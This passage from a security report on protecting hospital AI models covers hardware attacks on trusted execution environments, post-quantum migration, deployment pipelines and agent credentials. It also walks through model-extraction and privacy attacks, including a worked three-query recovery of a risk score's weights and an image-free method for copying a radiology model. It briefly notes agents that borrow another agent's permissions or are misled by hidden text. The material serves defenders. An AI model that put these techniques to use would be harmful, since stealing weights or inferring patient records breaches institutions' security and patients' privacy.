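| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential throughput, which gives the extra capacity a hospital would need to regain its original speed. Both figures fit the paper's advice to reserve 15–25% more capacity at first and then test with real work.

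Configuration matters because encryption slows communication with the GPU but barely affects its calculations. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 normally. In a synthetic test, one step of text generation needed about 181 instructions and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. Recording the instructions in advance and sending them as a single batch cut the slowdown to 4%.

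Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing tools, so a hospital should check their lowest figures on its own system. Even a 15% loss would probably be acceptable at Calder Point, because it prepares its summaries before appointments and can start a little earlier.

#### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require opening the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that both use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot.

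The attacks work because the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted data. With TEE.fail, the attacker records memory traffic and looks for repeats, which reveal enough about the hidden values to work out secret keys. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same physical memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. Preventing the attacks requires new hardware, because the encryption engine is built into the processor.

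*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestation reports on Intel TDX. An attacker with that key could forge a report for a machine with no protection, and Calder Point's key service would send that machine the data key. The paper also presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With that seed, an attacker could make an outdated machine appear fully updated, so the key service should reject Milan processors.

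*TEE Anchor* points out that an interposer is harder to install in a cloud provider's guarded data centre, but an attestation report does not normally show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that a protected machine is running in a known data centre. A hospital with its own servers needs locked rooms and a record of who enters them, and it should not rely on a TEE alone for protection against maintenance staff.

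### Models inside devices and phones

Suppose the vendor builds its classifier into a portable X-ray machine that has to work without a network connection. The machine must decrypt the weights by itself, so it contains everything needed to do so. An attacker can buy one second-hand and spend months trying to extract the weights.

The vendor can make this difficult by turning off the debugging ports and keeping the key in a security chip that releases it only after the machine has started with software signed by the vendor. But the weights still have to travel from the processor to ordinary memory chips. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure hardware, lists attacks on such data, including probing the connection between processor and memory, tampering with it, and reading the chips shortly after power-off.

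Giving each machine its own key stops a thief from using one machine's key to decrypt another's files, but every machine contains the same weights, so the thief still needs to break into only one to steal them.

Models on phones are even harder to protect because the vendor does not control the rest of the phone's software. The owner can unpack an app and copy any model file inside. If the file is encrypted, the app has to decrypt it before use, and an owner who has taken full control of the phone can read the decrypted model from the app's memory. A phone's security chip can protect the key but is generally too small to run the model.

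A manufacturer should assume that someone will eventually extract any weights it ships. It should keep models that might reveal identifiable records off the device, and test the classifier against attackers who have a full copy. The device also should not contain any secret that works elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's signing key or a password for its servers.

Keeping weights on secure servers, as RAND advises, would prevent attackers from extracting them from a portable machine, but the machine may be used where it has no network connection. Sending every image to a server also exposes more patient data. One compromise is to install a smaller model on the machine for urgent findings and keep the most valuable model on a server.

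### What level of security is realistic

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
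| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations |

RAND developed these levels for companies with the most advanced AI models, whose weights are worth far more to a foreign state than those of Calder Point's summariser. The hospital should treat level 2 as a realistic minimum and also adopt the level 3 measures that deal with insiders. These include keeping few copies of the weights, letting few people read them, requiring two people to approve exports, and keeping logs that somebody checks.

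Criminal groups attack hospitals, so the hospital faces level 3 attackers even if it cannot afford complete level 3 defences. These groups may also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give more power to attackers with few resources.

A hospital can't reach security levels 4 and 5. Nevo proposes a national programme just to get the leading AI systems to level 5. If Calder Point worries about theft by a foreign state, it can do more by reducing what a thief would gain, for example by removing identifying details from the notes before fine-tuning. It should use separate keys to encrypt the old model versions it keeps for investigations, and require two people to release a version.

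A small device maker can rent an HSM and confidential GPUs from a cloud company, which also provides the guards and locked rooms. This could bring the device maker's central copy of the weights close to level 3, if its engineers don't keep other copies on their laptops. Weights inside the devices it sells will probably stay at level 1 or 2. The company's methods are also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it.

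### Preparing for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most systems use to agree on encryption keys and make signatures. Nobody has built one yet. AES-256, which encrypts the weights themselves, is much less vulnerable because the best general quantum attack would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack does not affect systems in use.

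An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. Deans (2026), in *Eight tech firms back faster quantum-safe encryption. Where should healthcare start?*, explains that upgrading a connection later does not protect copies already captured. Calder Point should therefore start with connections that carry records that stay sensitive for a long time, such as genetic data. A classifier that the vendor will replace in three years is less urgent, since the old version will be worth little by the time anyone can decrypt it. The summariser's weights should get the same priority as patient records because the model was trained on notes from those records.

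NIST published three replacement standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared secret, from which they can make an AES key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA uses only hash functions.

#### The lattice results of November 2026

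On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not currently threaten either standard. It would take vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions.

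For a structured lattice with k components of size n, the result means that security grows more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. If k is fixed, the running time grows roughly as 2^(c·(log₂ n)²), where c is a constant. When n doubles from 256 to 512, (log₂ n)² rises from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about a quarter instead of roughly doubling. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, so this slower growth does not directly describe their stronger versions.

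CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level the application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly.

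Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST urged organisations to migrate faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

#### Unpublished discoveries about current cryptography

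A separate warning concerns the cryptography that hospitals use today. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice research.

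The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are broken or much weaker than people thought. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) bases this on a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators of classified systems to look for, which includes these curves but not RSA. This is suggestive at best, because none of the listed methods was approved for those systems anyway (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised moving quickly.

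Calder Point can act before settling this question. Valsorda recommends first replacing key exchange with a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve. An attacker would then have to break both to read the hospital's traffic.

Signatures take longer to replace. If the X-ray machine accepts updates signed with either ML-DSA or an old elliptic-curve key, an attacker who can break the old method can still install a false update. The vendor gains protection only when the machine stops accepting the old key. The same applies to signed models, since Sigstore's tools commonly sign with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key.

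#### Devices that will outlast their cryptography

Many hospital devices are not ready for post-quantum cryptography. In *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition*, Coker (2026) reports on a study by the security company Forescout of 2.5 million devices at more than 50 healthcare organisations. Only 6% of connected medical devices ran a version of SSH, a program for remote administration, that could support the transition, compared with 50% of ordinary computers. The headline goes further than this evidence, since manufacturers may be able to update the software on some of the remaining 94%. Of more than 5,500 systems exposed to the internet, including patient records and image archives, 31% supported TLS 1.3, the only version that works with the new post-quantum standards.

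The hospital also has to check every part of a record's route. Deans gives the example of an imaging portal that has a quantum-resistant connection to the outside but a gateway that still uses an older method to reach the archive. Someone spying on the second connection could record the same images.

An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish their migration, according to Matishak and Martin. The deadlines for the most important systems are earlier: 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, urges the health sector to plan now because the migration will take a long time.

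An X-ray machine that Calder Point buys in 2027 might still be in use in 2040. Before buying it, the hospital should ask whether the vendor can replace both the key exchange and the signature check through a software update. The hardware needs room for the new methods, since an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, while a common elliptic-curve signature is 64. If the old signature check is permanently built into a chip, the vendor may have to replace the chip or the whole machine.

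## Separating environments and securing the live pipeline

Someone whose account has permission to replace the classifier's weights can do so even if the weights are encrypted. Vendors and hospitals reduce this risk by running training, testing and clinical use ("production") in separate environments, each with its own storage and accounts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends this separation in its 2026 guide.

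Separating environments prevents accidents as well as attacks. Researchers often work in notebooks, interactive documents that mix code with its results. Suppose a Calder Point researcher tries a new fine-tuning method in a notebook and saves the result as "summariser-latest". If the live server loads its model from the same folder, clinicians will get an untested model the next time the server restarts.

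Testing needs its own environment because models do better on examples they have trained on than on new ones. Suppose 200 of the vendor's 1,000 test X-rays end up in the training set, and the new classifier gets all 200 right. If its accuracy on unfamiliar images is 85%, it gets 680 of the other 800 right and scores 88% overall. A leak like this could hide damage from poisoned data. Much the same problem arises when two X-rays of the same patient, taken a week apart, are split between training and testing, so the vendor should assign all of a patient's images to one or the other.

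Separate accounts also limit what a thief can reach. If one engineer's login opens the clinical notes, the training server and the live weights, whoever steals it gets access to all three. Separate accounts lose this benefit if one administrator account controls every environment or one backup server holds copies of everything.

### Releasing a new version of the X-ray model

Suppose Calder Point is using version 4 of the classifier and the vendor has retrained it as version 5. A controlled release could go as follows.

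1. The training job reads a signed version of the dataset in a restricted zone without internet access. It can write only to an output folder.
2. The vendor's software enters version 5 in a model registry, a database of model versions, with its root hash, dataset and training code. Nobody can overwrite the entry, so any correction becomes a new version.
3. A test job runs version 5 on sequestered X-rays, which the developers cannot open, and returns only the scores.
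4. A second person, who did not train the model, compares the scores with limits set in advance and approves the release. The registry rejects an approval from the account that submitted the model.
5. Calder Point's server fetches the approved version, checks its signature and loads it from storage that the server cannot write to.
6. Version 5 analyses live X-rays in "shadow mode" alongside version 4, but clinicians see only version 4's results.
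7. If version 5 does well, the hospital switches to it and keeps version 4 ready for a rollback.

Sequestered test data become less reliable as a vendor reuses them to choose between models. If a model's true sensitivity is 90% and the test set has 1,000 X-rays showing pneumonia, chance typically moves the score by about one percentage point either way. If the vendor tests 20 equally good versions and keeps the one that scores highest, that score will be almost two points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The vendor should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace the test images periodically.

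The second approver can stop a lone insider and catch honest mistakes, but can still miss an attack. Tamang's backdoor did not change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an approver looking at test scores would have let it through.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests shadow mode or a staged rollout where the risk justifies it. Shadow mode is good at revealing practical faults, such as one X-ray machine sending images with black and white reversed, but less good at measuring accuracy on rare conditions. If Calder Point takes 10,000 X-rays a month and 1% show a collapsed lung, a month's trial includes only 100 cases. If version 5 detects 90 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 83% and 94%.

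To roll back, the hospital has to restore version 4's settings along with its weights, because nobody has validated version 4 with version 5's alert threshold. Under the council's guide, hospitals should define the conditions for a rollback in advance, take a snapshot before each update, and stop withdrawn models from returning to clinical use. Calder Point can do the last of these with its signed list of approved versions.

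### How retraining reconnects the environments

The vendor will train version 6 partly on X-rays that version 5 analysed at Calder Point, so it needs a way to move images from production back to training. A holding area makes it harder for tampered images to reach the training set. Two jobs move the images, and no account can run both. The hospital's export job copies images into the holding area but has no access to the training set. The import job drops patients who appear in the test set, removes identifying details, screens the remaining images and saves them as a new signed dataset version.

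The labels can also carry errors from one version to the next. If version 5 wrongly reports "no finding" and a radiologist agrees too readily, the radiologist's report becomes a training label and version 6 learns the same mistake. Test sets built from such reports contain the error too, so the tests won't reveal it. To avoid this, radiologists can label a sample of images without seeing the model's output.

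Some systems keep updating their weights while in use. The live server then needs permission to change its own weights, which rules out read-only deployment, and there is no fixed version to validate. Calder Point has good reason to refuse continuous updating for a clinical model.

### Accounts for software and AI agents

The training job, the export job and the live server each need a way to log in. The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls the service accounts, keys, tokens and certificates they use "non-human identities." It tells hospitals to keep an inventory of these identities, replace their credentials on a schedule and revoke them when a system is retired.

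This matters more as hospitals adopt AI agents, language models that can take actions through other software. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, which found that 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were testing them.

If Calder Point turns its summariser into an agent that fetches records by itself, short-lived credentials are safer than a permanent password that opens every record, although the password would be the easiest option.

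1. Before an appointment, the summariser proves its identity to the hospital's credential service and requests that patient's record.
2. The service checks that the appointment exists and issues a token, a signed digital pass. The token names the summariser, the clinician and the patient, allows reading only, and expires after five minutes.
3. The record system checks the token, returns the record and logs the access.

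Someone who steals the token can read one record for five minutes. An intruder who controls the summariser's server can keep requesting tokens, but only for patients with appointments, and an unusual burst of requests would show up in the logs.

The council's guide requires the audit trail to identify both the AI system and the human who authorised it, so an agent must not run under a doctor's account. An agent that reads medication lists should not hold credentials that can change orders. Narrow permissions limit the damage if hidden text in a document misleads the agent. The guide also forbids agents from expanding their own permissions or creating new credentials.

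An agent with few permissions might still exceed them by asking an agent with more permissions for help. If the summariser cannot order tests but can tell a scheduling agent to order them, the limit on the summariser has no effect. Calder Point can prevent this by having the second agent act only within the permissions of whoever made the request.

The guide requires human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as changing a record, placing an order or messaging a patient. In the highest-risk systems, a person approves each such action. Medium-risk systems may carry out pre-approved routine actions with periodic review. Approving each action is safer only if the clinician reads the requests, which becomes less likely at 100 requests a day.

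Permissions that remain active after they are needed are also dangerous. In a 2024 case that Bettelheim describes, an Otter meeting assistant used a recurring calendar invitation to join a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. If the invitation had expired after each meeting, the assistant could not have used it to join this one.

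### Following an image or record to the model

An attacker without access to the classifier may still be able to alter the X-rays it receives. Calder Point's X-ray machine saves each image in DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images. The file contains the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the examination date. The machine sends the file to the picture archive, which passes a copy to the classifier's server. The server resizes the image and runs the model.

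*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed what an attacker could do along such a route. In a covert penetration test at a working hospital, the researchers attached a device to a CT scanner's network connection, then intercepted and altered scans. Their software cut a small block out of a scan, used a neural network to redraw it with or without signs of lung cancer, and pasted it back. It also added noise to hide the unnaturally smooth result.

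Three radiologists examined a mix of 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where the software had added it, and judged patients healthy in 94% of the cases where it had removed a real cancer. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed. A cancer-screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan.

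Three radiologists are a small sample, but they erred so often that a hospital should not rely on clinicians to spot forged images. Image generators have also improved greatly since 2019.

#### Encryption, sender checks and signatures

When one DICOM system contacts another, it sends its AE Title, a name of up to 16 characters. An archive can reject names not on its list, but this is a weak check because any computer can send a false name.

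Mutual TLS is much stronger because it encrypts the connection and requires each computer to prove that it holds the private key for a certificate the other trusts. It protects only one connection at a time, so the hospital needs it both from the X-ray machine to the archive and from the archive to the classifier. It doesn't protect images inside the archive, which handles them in readable form.

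DICOM also allows the X-ray machine to sign chosen parts of a file and store the signature inside it, so the signature stays with the image after it reaches the archive.

| Attack | AE Title check | Mutual TLS | Signature by the X-ray machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading images on the network | No protection | Prevents it | No protection |
| Altering images on the network | No protection | Prevents it | Reveals it |
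| Sending a forged image from another computer | Easy to evade | Prevents it | Reveals it |
| Altering an image in the archive | No protection | No protection | Reveals it |
| Altering an image before the machine signs it | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Signatures are hard to use because hospitals have good reasons to change image files. A signature that covers only the pixels doesn't stop an attacker from attaching a genuine X-ray to the wrong patient, but one that also covers the patient's ID becomes invalid when someone corrects a mistyped ID. The archive could keep the original file and record each correction as a separate signed entry.

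An attacker can also delete the signature. As long as some of Calder Point's older machines cannot sign images, the archive has to accept some unsigned ones. It should therefore keep a list of the machines that can sign, and reject any unsigned image that comes from one of them. The classifier's server has to check the signature before resizing the image, since resizing changes the pixels.

The summariser's inputs are harder to authenticate. A practice with an electronic connection to Calder Point can use mutual TLS, but the hospital can't reliably verify who sent a fax. It can label each document with its source and phone the practice on a known number if a fax contains a surprising change, such as the removal of an allergy. Even a verified sender can unknowingly forward a document that someone has tampered with.

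#### How many hospitals use these protections

Recent evidence comes mainly from scans of the public internet, where an image archive should not normally be visible. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* covers 3,627 DICOM servers that were visible in November and December 2025. Only 0.14%, or about five servers, used TLS, and 99.56% accepted connections without checking the AE Title. According to the HIPAA Journal, 1,189 of the servers were in the United States. Many were archives or workstations, which often serve as gateways to scanners. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) describes more than 30 further examples in the United Kingdom, though the company checked only that the systems responded.

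Unprotected medical image servers have been a problem for years. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem* reports 2,774 unprotected DICOM addresses in 2014 and 2,773 in 2016. Of these, the number fully open to outside communication rose from 719 to 804. In a 2019 study, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search. The methods differ too much to establish a trend, and some of the apparent servers may be security researchers' decoys, but there is no sign that the problem is going away.

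These figures do not show what share of all hospitals encrypt their images. A hospital that leaves its archive open to the internet is probably careless about other protections too, so the average hospital may do better. But hospitals may skip encryption on internal networks because they trust the firewall, and Mirsky and colleagues attacked from inside the network.

### When staff take the data elsewhere

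Separate environments cannot protect data that staff copy out of them. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports one such case from October 2026, in which a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool. *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) adds that the upload was a spreadsheet with names, record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but no Social Security numbers.

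The hospital told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete the data. The article does not establish whether the company kept any of the data or trained a model on it. Deleting the data would not undo any training.

Other cases in 2026 involved research. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone had accidentally uploaded a patient file to an external AI platform during a study approved by an ethics board. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that people at Weill Cornell Medicine entered radiology data into AI tools against the institution's privacy policies. Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

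Such tools appear to be widespread. In the survey that Bettelheim cites, 72% of respondents said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The security company Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, benefits if the problem looks serious. The figure also does not measure how often staff enter patient data.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends filters that inspect text on its way to outside AI services and block recognisable patient data, such as record numbers. Such a filter might have caught the Johns Hopkins spreadsheet. A filter that looked only for names and Social Security numbers would have missed the Weill Cornell data, which had record numbers and diagnoses but no names or Social Security numbers. Network filters also can't stop an employee from photographing a screen with a personal phone.

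The corrective steps in the Johns Hopkins article cover only policy and training. Blocking unapproved AI sites on hospital computers would help too, but staff use these sites because they save work, so Calder Point should also offer an approved tool that does the same job, under a contract that covers patient data.

### Logging, isolation and recovery

Suppose Calder Point discovers on 9 March that someone replaced the classifier's weights. To find out which patients the change affected, it needs a log of every prediction with the time, the account, the result, and hashes of the model and the X-ray. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to log both requests to a model and changes to its parameters. The live server should send its logs to a separate system where it can add entries but not edit them. Logs from the summariser may contain patient records, so they need the same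 protection as the records.

The hospital first takes the classifier out of clinical use and switches to its manual procedure. The guide tells hospitals to preserve the weights, settings and logs before repairing anything. If the attacker changed the weights only in memory, restarting the server would destroy the evidence, so staff should disconnect the server from the network and copy its memory before restarting it. They also revoke the server's credentials and isolate the systems that send it data.

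Staff may stop an agent halfway through a task, for example after it has cancelled a patient's appointment but before it has booked the new one. The guide therefore requires a way to interrupt agents mid-task and hold their remaining actions for a person to review. It also requires more than one person to authorise high-impact shutdowns, so Calder Point needs a second authoriser on call at night.

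If the logs show that the altered weights went live on 3 March, the model used them to process about 2,000 X-rays. The hospital can run a verified copy of the old version on the same images and have radiologists start with the cases where the two versions disagree. This does not work if the attacker altered the X-rays instead, because the verified model would make the same mistake on a forged image. The hospital would then have to check signatures or compare the archive with any originals still on the X-ray machine.

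Under the council's guide, the hospital can return the classifier to use only after finding and fixing the cause, then retesting the model against its original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. Clinicians also have to decide which patients need follow-up.

Until then, radiologists have to read X-rays without the classifier, and no software moves those showing a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the queue. The guide recommends that hospitals rehearse their manual procedures at least once a year, partly because staff who rely on a model for long enough can lose the skills to work without it.

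## Copying a model or exposing patient data through queries

Encryption can keep the weight file secret, but users still have to see the model's answers. When a radiologist at Calder Point submits an X-ray, the classifier uses its weights to calculate the probabilities it returns. Each answer therefore reveals a little about the weights, and sometimes about the patients in the training data.

### Working out a small model's weights

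Many clinical risk scores use logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score with two inputs, temperature (x₁) and heart rate (x₂), each scaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is high. The score is the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

An attacker does not know w₁, w₂ or b, but rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each exact probability therefore supplies one linear equation in these three unknowns, so the attacker can solve for them with three queries.

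| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | b = −2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2315 | −1.2 | w₁ + b = −1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The solution is b = −2.0, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 1.5. With these values, the attacker can score any patient without querying the hospital's model again. This works only if the three query points do not lie on a straight line. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal only b and the sum w₁ + w₂.

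Copying a logistic model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic models trained on public datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

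### Imitating a large model

Solving equations to recover a model's weights is impractical when there are billions of them. An attacker can instead train a copy on the model's answers. The copy has different weights but similar behaviour.

Attackers may be able to copy a medical model without medical images, which are hard to get. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used none to attack CheXagent, a model that writes radiology reports from chest X-rays. They started with 500 small photographs of everyday things. Each round of the attack had three steps.

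1. Send the photographs to CheXagent and train the copy on the reports that come back. CheXagent writes a report even for a photograph of a mushroom, but most of these reports are repetitive and mention no disease.
2. Have an ordinary language model write varied descriptions of normal and abnormal chests.
3. Add noise to each photograph, calculated to make the copy produce one of those descriptions. The noise often affects CheXagent in a similar way, so it writes a more varied report about the altered photograph.

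Three rounds took 1,500 queries. The table shows each model's RadGraph scores on two sets of real X-rays. The score measures how well the findings in a model's reports match those in radiologists' reports.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| General-purpose image model, before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Same model, trained on unaltered photographs | 12.5 | 14.0 |
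| Same model, after the full attack | 15.6 | 19.4 |

The copy reached about three quarters of CheXagent's score. Another copy reached 90% and 99%, but it had the same architecture as CheXagent and seems to have kept its image-processing part, an advantage a real attacker might not have. The scores compare each model with radiologists, not with CheXagent, so they show that the attacker obtained a useful report writer, but not that the copy makes the same mistakes as CheXagent. That matters to someone who wants to practise attacks on the copy.

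### Learning about the patients

Queries can also reveal who was in the training data, or what their records contained.

Membership inference relies on models often being slightly more confident about records they trained on. The attacker already has a patient's record, runs it through the model and guesses that it was in the training data (a "member") if the confidence is high enough. Researchers test this on known members and non-members. They often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. This average can hide serious exposure. Suppose an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members flags 100 members and one non-member, and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is only about 0.505, but 100 of the 101 people it flags are members. A good test therefore also measures how many members the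 attack catches when false alarms are very rare.

Model inversion means searching for the input to which the model gives the highest probability for some class. Researchers judge the result by how closely it resembles a real training image. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model covering 40 people. Reconstructing all the faces by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the copy then yielded equally recognisable faces without further queries to the original. But each class in that model was one person. The "pneumonia" class in Calder Point's classifier covers thousands of patients, so inversion would probably produce a blurry, typical pneumonia X-ray that matches no individual patient.

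Verbatim memorisation is a language model's ability to reproduce its training text word for word. To measure it, researchers give the model the opening of a training document and count how often it completes the next passage exactly. They can also add an invented sentence to the training data, such as one giving a fake patient's phone number, and check whether the trained model assigns that number a higher probability than random ones. France's data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that models tend to memorise duplicated and unusual records first. Hospital notes contain plenty of both, partly because clinicians copy text from one note to the next.

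### A common pattern or one patient's secret

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, tried to distinguish ordinary clinical inference from the disclosure of memorized patient data. In its example, a model can reasonably infer tuberculosis in a 36-year-old from weight loss and a cough. But if it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because that patient's diagnosis was in the training data, it has revealed private information.

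The researchers tested EHRMamba2, a model that takes a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests and predicts the next codes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records, so they could compare its output with the real histories. They prompted it with a patient's age alone or with the start of the record, leaving out any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the generated histories contained that diagnosis.

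| Sensitive diagnosis | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

When given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. An attacker who already has 50 codes from someone's record can learn more. But these figures do not by themselves show memorisation, because a good model would also make correct predictions about patients outside its training data. In one case it predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little beyond a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat that prediction as suspicious, though falls and heavy drinking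 often occur together.

To investigate such cases, the team changed the patient's age and kept the other codes the same. If the prediction disappears after a small change in age, the model may have memorized one patient's record. In the two cases they describe in detail, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. The method is imperfect because real medical risks also vary with age.

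Membership inference tests showed no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and those outside it, even with long stretches of their records. The most worrying results came from prompts containing a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these involved sensitive conditions, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode.

This is fairly reassuring about EHRMamba2, but less so about Calder Point's summariser, which was trained on free text and generates it. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite work by Lehman and colleagues in which simple probes failed to extract identifiers from a language model trained on clinical notes, but more advanced attacks remained a concern.

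*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describe a cleaner way to tell whether a result reflects a general pattern or exposes a particular patient. The method compares a result produced from the full dataset with one produced without the patient's records. For a model, this means training one version with her records and one without. If both versions predict hepatitis C for her, the prediction comes from other people's data, but if only the version trained on her records does, the prediction exposes her. Training is partly random, so comparing one pair of models can give a misleading result, and repeating this for every patient would take far too much computation. Researchers usually train a few dozen models on random halves of the data instead.

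### Limiting access and answers

Requiring a login for every query keeps outsiders away and links each query to an account. It doesn't stop an authorised user, or someone with a stolen password, from copying the model.

Rate limits slow such a user down, but no workable limit protects a model that can be copied in three queries. Calder Point's classifier handles about 10,000 X-rays a month, so the 1,500 queries that Shen and colleagues used amount to less than five days of normal traffic. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch the attack to 15 days, but an attacker with ten accounts would need only a day and a half.

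Monitoring can detect unusual queries. A filter that rejects anything other than a chest X-ray would probably have blocked the altered photographs, though an attacker could switch to public X-rays. Having the classifier's server accept only images sent from the picture archive is safer, because users then cannot submit arbitrary files.

Giving less precise answers offers only limited protection. If the sepsis score were rounded to a whole percentage, the three answers would be 12%, 23% and 38%, and the attacker would calculate b = −1.99, w₁ = 0.78 and w₂ = 1.50, which is nearly right. Returning only a label, such as "sepsis likely", protects the model better. Tramèr and colleagues still copied label-only models with more than 99% agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The drawback is that doctors can no longer tell a 51% risk from a 99% one. Shen and colleagues point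 out that existing defences, which add noise to a classifier's probabilities, do not suit models that write reports, and that the reports have to stay accurate. They did not test any defences against their attack.

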